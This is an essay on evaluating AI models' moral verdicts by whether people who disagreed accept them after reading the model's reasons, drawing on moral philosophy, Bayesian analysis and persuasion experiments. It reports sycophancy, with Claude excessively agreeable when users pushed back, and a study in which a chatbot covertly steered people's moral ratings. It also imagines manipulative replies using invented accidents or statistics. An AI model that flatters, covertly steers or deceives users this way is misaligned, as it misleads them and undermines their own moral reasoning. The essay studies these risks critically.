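# Judging a Model's Moral Verdicts by Whether People Accept Them After Hearing Its Reasons

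## What is the test, and why would anyone use it?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give moral judgments. If someone asks whether it is wrong to read a teenager's messages or to skip a friend's wedding, a model will usually give a verdict (that the act is right, wrong or permissible) and some reasons for it. When the model's verdict differs from that of the person who asked, the endorsement test is one proposed way to decide which is better. If people who first rejected the model's verdict accept it after hearing the reasons, it counts as the better one.

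The proposal is meant to address a practical problem in how researchers evaluate AI. An obvious weakness is that people change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### The trouble with scoring against human answers

To measure how well a model does a task, evaluators need something to compare its answers with. Ethics has no answer key that everyone accepts, as arithmetic does, so researchers usually score the model against moral judgments collected from people, called a human reference standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In all but one, researchers asked models for verdicts, and in 52 (75%) they compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, which ranged from crowdworkers' labels to experts' opinions.

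Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, for example, trained Delphi, an early system for moral questions, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. They counted an answer as correct when it matched the crowd's, which happened 92.8% of the time on examples it hadn't seen. They offered Delphi as a description of what people think, without endorsing particular judgments as correct, and warned that a model built this way is prone to the prejudices its crowdworkers share.

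With scores of this kind, a model can match the human labels but never surpass them, because evaluators have to count every disagreement as the model's error. If the label on some case is mistaken, a model loses a mark for giving the right answer and gains one for repeating the mistake. The top score goes to whichever model reproduces the human labels exactly, errors included.

While models made plenty of obvious mistakes, judging them hardly required a theory of moral expertise. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when Delphi appeared, called exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child "good". Newer models make fewer such mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority on between 88.3%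 and 88.9% of the cases, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. The first measure compares a model with a majority and the second compares individuals, but the results suggest that these models disagree with people about as often as people disagree with one another.

Each of the three models still disagreed with the majority on about 55 to 60 cases. The model may have been wrong in some of them and the annotators in others, and some may be cases where reasonable people differ. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. They can't tell from a percentage of matches which of these explanations fits each disagreement.

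Evaluators could instead score the reasoning, as *MoReBench* (2025) does by checking a model's answer against a list of the considerations and steps that a good moral analysis should include. This is more informative than a bare verdict, because models and people can reach the same verdict on different grounds. Machidon and colleagues had annotators name the principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, behind their judgments of everyday wrongs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in principles averaged 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model.

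But a list of criteria written by people is a human standard too, and if its writers overlooked a relevant point, a model that raises it gets no credit. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a search for such omissions. Models and human philosophers wrote criteria for the same dilemmas. The researchers then removed the points that both had made and checked whether the models' remaining criteria included relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out.

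Snoswell and colleagues go further, arguing that moral ground truth is out of reach outside extreme cases. They say evaluators should ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it justifies them well, and whether it judges similar cases alike. Evaluators would then stop penalising models merely for disagreeing, but they would also largely give up on determining who judged better when a model and a person reach different verdicts that are both reasonable.

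The endorsement test keeps that question and still uses human judgment as the standard, but it measures that judgment after people have heard the case against their first answer. It rests on the idea that a judgment people hold on reflection deserves more trust than the one they started with. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has expressed the related hope that its model will help people see better.

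### How the test runs

The procedure has five steps.

1. A person reads a description of an act and gives a verdict on it, before seeing anything the model has written.
2. The model gives its own verdict on the same description. If the two verdicts differ, the person is a dissenter. People who already agree with the model drop out of the count.
3. The dissenter reads the model's verdict and its reasons.
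4. The dissenter answers the original question again.
5. The evaluators draw an inference. If the dissenter now accepts the model's verdict, they count it as better than the dissenter's first one. If the dissenter holds out, the model gets no credit, though this does not show that its verdict was wrong. It may have put a good case badly.

Suppose a man sells his old car to a stranger, knowing that the gearbox slips on cold mornings. The buyer takes a test drive on a warm afternoon, asks nothing about the gearbox and pays the full price. Was the seller wrong to keep quiet?

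Ruth, a participant in the test, says the seller did not act wrongly, because buyers should check what they are buying and he told no lies. The model's verdict is that he did act wrongly. According to its reply, a seller may leave buyers to find whatever an ordinary inspection would reveal, but a drive on a warm afternoon could not have revealed this fault. The seller also knew that the buyer was paying for a better car than he was getting, and could have corrected the buyer's mistake with one sentence. Ruth considers the reply and answers again, this time saying that the seller acted wrongly. The evaluators score the case for the model because someone who disagreed with its verdict, and had a reason for disagreeing, now shares it.

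One person changing their mind is not much evidence, so evaluators would want many dissenters. Suppose 200 people read about the car. At first, 120 agree with the model that the seller acted wrongly, and 80 disagree. After reading the model's reasons, 36 of those 80 change their verdict, so the test result is 45%. The basic proposal doesn't say how high that share must be before anyone should call the model's verdict better.

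The 45% is easy to confuse with two other measures. The first is the share of people who agreed with the model at the outset, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. It measures how popular the verdict was before the model argued for it. The second adds the converts, for a total of 156 out of 200, or 78%, assuming nobody moves the other way. This looks much better than 45%, but most of those people already agreed with the model. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports the same problem in its own study. When people already hold a strong opinion, their response to an AI may only reflect whether it agrees with them.

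The other measure is how highly people rate the model's reasoning. Several of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed report that people rated models' moral reasoning as good as or better than humans'. But rating an argument is different from accepting its conclusion. Ruth could give the model's reply nine out of ten for clarity and still think the seller did nothing wrong. She could also find the reply preachy but be unable to reject its point.

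### Four ways to change one's mind

By the end of the test, Ruth has given the evaluators two verdicts, first "not wrong" and then "wrong". Something in the reply persuaded her, where persuasion means any change of view that a message causes, whether or not its reasons are good. At least four different explanations could account for the change.

Ruth may have gained moral understanding, which means grasping why a verdict is right well enough to explain it and apply the reason to new cases. If someone asks her about a seller who fails to mention a dent in the door, she says he did nothing wrong, since the buyer could see the dent. If someone describes a landlord who shows a flat only at noon because the bar downstairs is deafening at night, she recognises the same wrong as in the gearbox case.

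She may instead have deferred. Deference is accepting a verdict because the adviser gave it, without seeing why it is right. Ruth reads the same reply, supposes that a system trained on so much writing about ethics probably knows best, and accepts the verdict. Faced with the dent or the noisy bar, she would have to ask the model again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real conversations with AI. Users discussing their spending, dating or careers repeatedly asked the AI whether they were doing the right thing. They answered its judgments with "you're right" and "I'll do it", and frequently adopted its standards without independent moral reasoning.

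Deference can be sensible, as when a patient takes a doctor's word. In the endorsement test, though, Ruth's deference is evidence that she trusts the model, and the evaluators are trying to learn whether the model deserves that trust on moral questions. Deferring may also harm Ruth. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) argue in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that being convinced by a model's reasons can support a person's moral growth, while deferring to the model can prevent or even reverse it.

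Ruth could also be persuaded by a poor argument. Suppose the reply had been that the seller acted wrongly because the buyer might come back angry, and it is wrong to make people angry. Ruth considers this and finds it convincing. Nobody has deceived her, and she is not taking the model's word for anything. But the same argument would make it wrong for her to refuse to lend money to a short-tempered cousin. She now accepts a verdict that may well be right, without a good reason from the reply.

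The last possibility is manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. The reply might describe a fatal accident that never happened, or play on the guilt Ruth had mentioned over a sale of her own. Manipulation can also be polite. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful, neutral and calm and to avoid coercion, but also to steer people's moral ratings without ever stating the direction. It is debatable whether hidden steering is always manipulation, but people cannot allow for an aim that is concealed from them.

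Real changes of mind are probably messier than these four stories. Ruth might follow half of the argument and trust the model for the rest. The evaluators were hoping for understanding, but they can't tell from a second verdict of "wrong" how she reached it.

### Moral advice at scale

Chatbots could now change a great many people's minds. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and finds that in about 6% of them the person wanted to know what they should do in their own life. Anthropic sorted these requests into nine subjects. Ethics was not among the four largest, but questions about relationships or parenting, which Anthropic counted separately, often have a moral side too.

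People seem to be asking AI for moral verdicts more often. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people hand over personal questions to AI, including whether something is right or wrong. They separated requests for a ready-made judgment from requests for help in thinking a matter through. In 68,000 public prompts, the share of requests in which people treated the model as an authority on moral and other personal matters rose between 2023 and 2026. Another 52 people who donated their own chat histories tended to underestimate how often they treated AI this way.

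What people say in the abstract about AI moral advice may be a poor guide to how they respond when they see it. Most would not prefer to take ethical advice from a computer, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, but a Wharton School study found that attitudes change once people see how good the advice can be. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025, which found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from chatbots. The main explanation for the link was a general habit of seeking moral guidance from many sources, and a lesser one was a view of chatbots as moral authorities. People who hold that view seem likely to defer to a chatbot.

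In ordinary use, the model sometimes gives way to the user. Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. It is harder to tell how often the user gives way. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, because they do not record what the person would have thought without the conversation.

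## Why would a change of mind be evidence that a verdict is better?

In the last step of the endorsement test, when Ruth comes to accept the model's verdict on the car sale, the evaluators count this in the verdict's favour. Moral philosophers drew similar inferences long before language models existed. Several of them proposed that when nobody can check a moral judgment against an answer key, we should ask what people think once they are well placed to judge, though they were fairly strict about what "well placed" means.

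### Judges who know both sides

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can compare two pleasures by consulting people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, Mill thinks we may call it the better pleasure. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, reads this as a claim that the judgment of experienced people is our only way to measure which pleasure is better.

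A defender of the endorsement test can use much of Mill's argument. Before reading the model's reply, Ruth may have considered only the case for her own verdict. Afterwards she knows a case for each, so her second answer is better informed than her first. But Mill's judges know both pleasures from experience, and Ruth has only read a paragraph for a couple of minutes. Mill also wanted near-unanimity. In the imagined run, all 80 dissenters read the same reasons, but 36 changed their verdict and 44 didn't, so the people who had heard both sides were split.

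Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later settle for the lower ones. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher kind and were no longer qualified to compare the two. That may be true of some of them, but a method that disqualifies judges for choosing wrongly can never produce evidence against its user's view. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they assumed that anyone the model's reasons didn't persuade had failed to understand them.

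In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the political philosopher John Rawls defines "competent moral judges" without mentioning what they conclude. He explains that if he had picked the judges by their verdicts, it would be circular to cite their agreement as support for those verdicts. Instead, his judges have ordinary intelligence and know the facts of the case. They look for reasons on each side, reconsider when they hear new ones, watch for their own prejudices, and can imagine what a conflict means to the people in it.

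Rawls used these judges to test moral principles, and one of his tests closely resembles the endorsement test. A principle gains support if competent judges come to accept it after weighing it freely in open discussion and comparing it with their own judgments. It gains more if people who see that it conflicts with one of their judgments decide that the judgment was mistaken. Rawls gives the example of people who condemn someone for a trait that person could not have chosen to change. When someone points out the rule against blaming people for such things, he says, they often keep the rule and drop the judgment. He adds that finding out what misled them, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, is desirable but not essential.

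Ruth may be able to meet that last request. She could say that she had assumed any careful buyer would find the fault, but learned from the reply that this buyer could not have. This explanation would make her change of mind more convincing, because it gives a reason to distrust the first verdict as well as a reason to accept the second.

Most answers in an endorsement test would still not be what Rawls called considered judgments. He excluded hypothetical cases and wanted a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned could state their side. He also wanted judgments to be stable, meaning that competent people make the same judgment about similar cases at other times and places. The car sale is invented, the seller never gets to speak, and Ruth answers minutes after reading one argument. Rawls was also testing principles across many cases, which gives a bad principle far more chances to fail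 than a bad verdict has in a single sale.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls called the end point of this kind of reflection "reflective equilibrium". People reach it by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls held that the best account of someone's sense of justice matches the judgments they reach in equilibrium, not the ones they held before considering any theory. This is probably the most direct support in the literature for trusting Ruth's second answer over her first.

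The reflective equilibrium that interests moral philosophers follows reflection on every plausible view and all the relevant arguments. Rawls admitted that nobody can manage this, but reading one reply that defends one verdict falls far short of it. Rawls also suspected that the judgments people start from, or "the course of reflection itself", might affect where they end up. He set that question aside as out of reach, but anyone using the endorsement test can't do so as easily, because the model's reply guides the reflection.

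Richard Brandt raised a more basic objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. If people's initial moral beliefs have no claim to be credible, then making them consistent may only produce a consistent fiction. Defenders reply that someone who has considered the alternatives and resolved the contradictions in their beliefs typically has a more credible view than someone who has done neither. That seems right to me as a comparison between two people, but this reply gives the most credit to people who have considered several alternatives, and the test presents only one.

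### Advice from a better-informed self

Other philosophers have asked what a person would want with full information. Peter Railton's version, from "Moral Realism" (1986), concerns what is good for a person, not what is right or wrong. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes him as saying that people doubt that something they want is really good for them when they feel that they know too little or have not thought about it rationally enough. More knowledge and better thinking should then make their answer more trustworthy.

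Railton considers the extreme case. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The result is A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. We ask this rather than what A+ wants for himself because A+ may have no use for things that A needs. For example, someone who knows everything has no wish to take a first-aid course, but may well want his ignorant self to take one.

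The endorsement test gives Ruth a little more of the information that "Ruth+", her fully informed self, would have, but partial information can move her verdict away from the one Ruth+ would give. Suppose a model persuades people that a nurse was wrong to leave her shift an hour early, but omits that her replacement had already arrived. These people know more than they did before, but their verdict is now further from the one they would give if they knew everything.

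Connie Rosati made two objections to full-information views, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review of her paper. She first objects that a person may not care about what these views' ideal adviser cares about. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts people when a friend keeps pointing out their faults. If the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to them. Rosati also objects that such an adviser may be impossible. Some choices are between becoming very different people, such as someone attentive to others and someone resolutely obtuse. An adviser who could appreciate both lives from the inside might no longer have a settled character on which to base a preference.

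Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also notes that her arguments apply to knowing everything, and might not apply to knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. Rosati's objection is less of a problem for the endorsement test than for Railton, because the test relies on the opinion of the actual Ruth, with her own character and concerns. However, she is only slightly better informed when she gives it.

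### Philosophers and the order of the questions

These arguments all depend on the assumption that reflection tends to remove influences people would themselves reject as irrelevant. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested that assumption on the people who should be best at reflecting.

They used the trolley problem, a family of cases that almost every philosopher knows. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into its path. Some people think the two acts are morally equivalent, and others think pushing is worse. Whichever view a person holds, it should not depend on which case they read first.

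In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that it did. In a post on the study, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011), Schwitzgebel reported the share of people who rated the two acts the same.

| Who judged the cases | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
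| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with a competence or specialization in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The explanation seems to be that verdicts on Push are fairly firm and verdicts on Switch are not. People who have just condemned pushing tend to judge the switch more harshly to match, but those who start by accepting the switch still condemn pushing.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and how they would respond to different versions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering but had no time limit. Everyone rated Switch and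 either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

Of all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed another case, a move from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases equal ratings in one order and 56% did in the other.

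The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people spent, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it reduced the effect of order. Wording also affected people's choices. Given a safe and a risky response to a disaster, 79% of philosophers chose the risky one when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved.

People's stated reasons may shift along with their verdicts. In the first study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Schwitzgebel suggested in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that some philosophers had picked a principle afterwards to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced. The evidence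 for this shift in reasons is weaker, because the 2015 study did not reproduce it. In that study, 59% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw Push first.

The results show that trained people can think carefully, feel that they have judged a case on its merits, and still give an answer that depends on something irrelevant. They don't show that reflection is useless. Fifteen seconds is a short time to think, trolley cases are strange, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the results and still inclined to believe that enough expertise would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, in defense of reflective equilibrium, that people who learn about order effects can take them into account. But in the endorsement test every dissenter hears the model's reasons last, with no rebuttal after them, and the same people might reach a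 different verdict if they heard the arguments in another order.

### How much is one change of mind worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how strong a change of mind is as evidence, even if it is imperfect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's verdict is either better or worse than the dissenter's. The rule gives the probability of each after the dissenter switches. The vertical bar means "given".

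P(better | switch) = P(switch | better) × P(better) / P(switch)

P(worse | switch) = P(switch | worse) × P(worse) / P(switch)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(switch) and leaves an equation in odds:

**P(better | switch) / P(worse | switch) = [P(better) / P(worse)] × [P(switch | better) / P(switch | worse)]**

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds that the model's verdict is better once we know that the dissenter switched. The right side contains the prior odds, which are the odds before we knew this, and the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the switch should change them. The likelihood ratio is how often people switch to the model's verdict when it is better, divided by how often they switch to it when it is worse.

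Suppose the model's verdict is equally likely to be better or worse, and dissenters switch to it 40% of the time when it is better and 35% of the time when it is worse. A switch then has a likelihood ratio of 40/35, or about 1.14, which raises the probability that the verdict is better from 50% to about 53%. If dissenters switched only 5% of the time when the verdict is worse, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to about 89%.

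Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose there are 200 disagreements, each with one dissenter, and the model is right in half of them. At the first pair of rates, 40 people switch to a better verdict and 35 to a worse one, so 40 of the 75 switches are improvements. At the second pair, 40 of the 45 switches are improvements.

The model is equally successful at defending better verdicts in both examples. The examples differ in how often it persuades people to accept worse ones, which the basic endorsement test does not measure. When 45% of dissenters accept the verdict about the gearbox, the evaluators have one switching rate for one verdict, and they don't know whether it is the rate for when the model is right or when it is wrong.

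A more persuasive model could make the test less informative. If people switched to its verdict 80% of the time when the verdict was better and 75% of the time when it was worse, a switch would raise the probability that the verdict was better from 50% to only about 52%. The model would change twice as many minds as in the first example, but each change would be slightly weaker evidence.

If Ruth simply defers to the model, she would presumably have deferred to the opposite verdict too. Manipulation can also work in either direction. Deference and manipulation therefore add to both the top and the bottom of the ratio and pull it towards 1. Suppose that 30% of dissenters would accept whatever the model told them, and another 10% switch only when it gives them a good reason, which it can do only for the better verdict. Then 40% switch to the better verdict when the model argues for it, 30%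 switch to the worse one when the model argues for that, and a switch takes the probability to about 57%. The case for the test therefore depends on good reasons being easier to find for better verdicts, and on people recognising them.

The prior odds also matter. For example, nobody would have given GPT-3's verdict about the nuclear bomb even odds to begin with. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, even a likelihood ratio of 8 would leave the probability below 1%.

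### Why a thousand converts are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Many independent switches could together be strong evidence, even if each is weak. With the weak ratio of 1.14, ten would multiply the odds by about 3.8 and raise the probability to 79%. A hundred would raise the odds to more than 600,000 to 1. This calculation ignores the people who held firm, who would lower the odds again, and it has a more serious problem.

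Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the switches are independent. Once we know whether the verdict is better, learning that one person switched must not help us predict whether the next person will. This condition fails when everyone reads the same argument. Suppose the reply about the gearbox includes an invented statistic on how often such faults cause crashes. If the statistic fools one reader, it will probably fool many others, and even a thousand switches could result from the same mistake.

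With enough readers, the evaluators learn almost exactly how persuasive this argument is for people like these. They then need to ask how often the model could argue as persuasively for a worse verdict. Suppose it could do so for 80% of better verdicts and 60% of worse ones. If the verdict initially had a 50% chance of being better, the argument's persuasiveness raises that to about 57%, or 80/(80 + 60). Having a million readers instead of a thousand would not raise it further.

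Having more readers makes the measured switching rate more precise. If 45% of dissenters switch, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way with 80 dissenters and about 3 with 1,000. This precision is only about how people respond to the argument, though it is easy to mistake for confidence in the verdict.

Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out once his method covered many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. A test with only one argument lacks that variety. Using a thousand readers may cancel out their private biases, but it can't correct for a flaw in the text they all read. Different arguments for the same verdict, written by models that tend to make different mistakes, would add more evidence than more readers would.

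### People who switch without hearing an argument

Some dissenters would change their answer even if the model told them nothing. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people in each of six dilemmas whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five. Six to eight days later they asked the same questions again, changing only the characters' names and giving no arguments in between.

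Participants changed 49% of their ratings on a seven-point scale. Many of these shifts were small, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, with a range of 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. An earlier study, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), found that the changes were not easily explained by people thinking about the cases during the week and finding reasons to change their minds. In *How stable are moral judgments* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2022), the researchers say they looked into three possible explanations and found no evidence for any of them.

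If 14% of the 80 dissenters, or about 11 people, would have switched anyway, the model's reasons account for only about 25 of the 36 who switched. The number who would have switched anyway could be lower, because people who answer again after a few minutes probably remember their first answer and may want to be consistent. It could also be higher, because people who found the car case difficult may waver more than people given a trolley problem.

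Selecting dissenters makes the problem worse. Suppose nobody has a settled view about the gearbox, and everyone has a 60% chance of answering "wrong" each time we ask. Of 200 people, 120 agree with the model at first and 80 disagree. If we asked again without presenting any argument, 48 of the 80 dissenters would now agree with the model, giving it a success rate of 60%. Another 48 people, from the original 120, would have switched to disagreeing, but the basic procedure wouldn't count them because it excludes everyone who agreed at first.

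The remedy is a no-argument control, in which evaluators ask some randomly chosen dissenters the question again after the same interval, without showing them the model's verdict or reasons. The difference between the two groups' switching rates is the effect of the model's message.

Spontaneous switching also weakens the likelihood ratio, since it happens whether or not the model is right. In the favourable example above, the rates were 40% and 5%. If another 14% of dissenters switch spontaneously in both situations, the rates become 54% and 19%, and the probability that the verdict is better falls from 89% to about 74%. Evaluators can measure this switching with a control group that hears no argument. They still can't determine whether the remaining switches came from good reasons, because a misleading argument would also change more minds than no argument.

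### What does it mean when few people switch?

A dissenter who holds out is some evidence against the model's verdict, but usually not much. Suppose 40% of dissenters switch when the verdict is better and 5% switch when it is worse. Then 60% hold out when it is better and 95% when it is worse, so one holdout lowers the probability that the verdict is better from 50% to about 39%. If the switching rates are 40% and 35%, the probability falls only to 48%.

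A low rate of switching across a whole group is harder to interpret, because it has to be compared with the model's usual rates. Suppose only 8 of the 80 dissenters switch, or 10%. If this model normally wins over 12% of dissenters when its verdict is better and 3% when it is worse, 10% suggests the verdict is better.

People may reject a better verdict for many reasons. The model may have argued badly, or at such length that people stopped following. Those who disagree may also have something at stake. If the evaluators put the noisy flat case to landlords with noisy flats to let, few might agree that showing them only at noon is wrong. Rawls would not have counted those landlords' judgments, since he excluded judges who stand to gain from their decision.

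But evaluators can't use these excuses freely. If they count every switch in the model's favor and explain away every refusal to switch, they repeat Mill's mistake and build a test that the model cannot fail. They would do better to decide in advance who is competent to judge the case and what switching rate they would expect from a better verdict, and then accept the result if the actual rate is well below that.

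## Do people who disagree with a model change their verdict when it argues?

Evaluators can't tell whether a switching rate is high or low until they know how often models change people's verdicts in general. In the experiment that most resembles the endorsement test, about a third of participants reversed their verdict on a trolley case after reading a model's argument against it. In other experiments, researchers had models argue for opposite verdicts on the same question, and people tended to move towards whichever verdict the model defended. Most of these experiments used models from December 2022 to late 2024, although several were published in 2026.

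### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl first asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT’s release, rewording the question several times and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

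A week later they showed these answers to US residents online. Each participant read either the switch case or the bridge case, a version of Push in which the victim is a large stranger on a bridge. Participants also read one of the answers, which they were told came from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and then said whether the sacrifice was right. There were 24 conditions, combining two cases, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer.

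The advice influenced verdicts in both cases, but more in the bridge case. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up in which people took advice just as readily without an argument, gives the percentages for the bridge case: 63% of people approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT's advice favored it, and 25% when the advice opposed it. When the same advice came from a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Most people normally condemn pushing, so advice in favor of it reversed the majority verdict.

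Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without any advice, but only 67% thought the same of the other participants.

The 80% figure doesn't prove people misjudged themselves. A gap of 38 percentage points means that at least 38% of people would have answered differently depending on which advice they saw. But each person saw only one piece of advice, and about half the time it would have matched the verdict they were going to give anyway. The advice could therefore have changed as few as 19% of verdicts in that condition, close to the 20% of all participants who said they might have answered differently.

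The verdicts that people claimed they would have given without advice are better evidence. If people had correctly recognised the advice's influence, those verdicts would not have depended on which advice they had read. But they did, and in most conditions the gap between people who had read different advice was no smaller than in their actual verdicts. The number of people who admitted to being influenced may have been about right, but many of them seem not to have been the ones who were influenced. Evaluators running an endorsement test therefore can't find out whether the model's reasons changed Ruth's mind just by asking her.

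Krügel and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so the gap between the groups shows that it affected verdicts. They did not ask for verdicts before showing the advice, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed position, although the computational linguist Pablo Haya wrote in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) that a significant number of participants did. It also doesn't show what share of dissenters the advice won over, because no group judged the cases without advice.

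How we read the percentages depends heavily on how many people would have approved of pushing without any advice. Assume that nobody moves away from the advice they get. If 25% would have approved without advice, the advice against pushing changed no verdicts, and the advice in favor persuaded 38 of every 75 people who disagreed with it (51%). If 45% would have approved, the advice in favor persuaded 18 of every 55 dissenters (33%), and the advice against persuaded 20 of every 45 (44%).

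### The people left out of the analysis

The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed the answers of only 767 (41%). At the end of the experiment they asked participants who had advised them and which way the advice went, and they excluded everyone who got either question wrong. They registered this rule in advance, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results. The rule is also sensible, since people who don't know what the advice was are unlikely to have weighed it.

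The rule can still distort the results. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that when a check comes after the treatment, the treatment may affect who passes. The remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. This can happen even when failure rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each group. The risk grows as fewer people pass. The bias can go in either direction. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons and kept all the participants, they found stronger support for the original conclusion.

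The rule could have exaggerated the effect in the trolley experiment. A participant might skim the advice against pushing, answer that pushing is right, and then guess that the advice agreed with him when the researchers ask what it was. He fails the check, so the analysis excludes someone whose answer the advice didn't change. Nobody knows how many people did this. The advice clearly had a large effect on the people who remembered it, but its effect on everyone who saw it was probably smaller.

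### Arguing with people who have already answered

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, did record first verdicts. They tested 130 people in Japan individually and in person, 56 of them aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Each person read both trolley cases aloud and rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate".

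The experimenter then reminded participants of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite verdict. Participants read this aloud too and rated the case again. GPT-4o had written the arguments in advance, in autumn 2024. Each argued from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. Because all participants read an argument against their own verdict, they all counted as dissenters under the endorsement test.

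In the switch case 42 people crossed the midpoint of the scale, and in the bridge case 48 did.

| Share who reversed their verdict | Switch case | Bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults (56) | 23.21% | 32.14% |
| Older adults (74) | 39.19% | 40.54% |
| Everyone (130) | 32.31% | 36.92% |

The older adults reversed more often, but a difference this large would appear about 8% of the time even if age had no effect. There is stronger evidence that they moved further along the scale in the switch case. Age is also hard to separate from familiarity with language models, because 84% of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12% of the older group.

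In the bridge case, older adults who reversed their verdict scored lower than those who didn't on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test. This is a little worrying for the endorsement test, which relies on dissenters being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. However, Tamura and colleagues found no such pattern among older adults in the switch case, or among younger adults in either case. In both cases, how difficult people had found their first judgment predicted whether they reversed it. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with it made a detectable difference.

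The GPT-4o study had no control group that answered twice without reading an argument, and none that read a counterargument from a human. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint after about a week without any argument. If the same share of people in the GPT-4o study would have reversed their verdicts without an argument, GPT-4o's arguments account for reversals by roughly 18% of participants in the switch case and 23% in the bridge case.

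The true figure could be higher, since the experimenter had just reminded people of their first answers and they may have wanted to be consistent. But the setting may also have pushed people to switch. If an experimenter repeats your answer and then plays you an AI's case against it, you might well conclude you were wrong. Participants learned that there were no correct answers only after the second rating.

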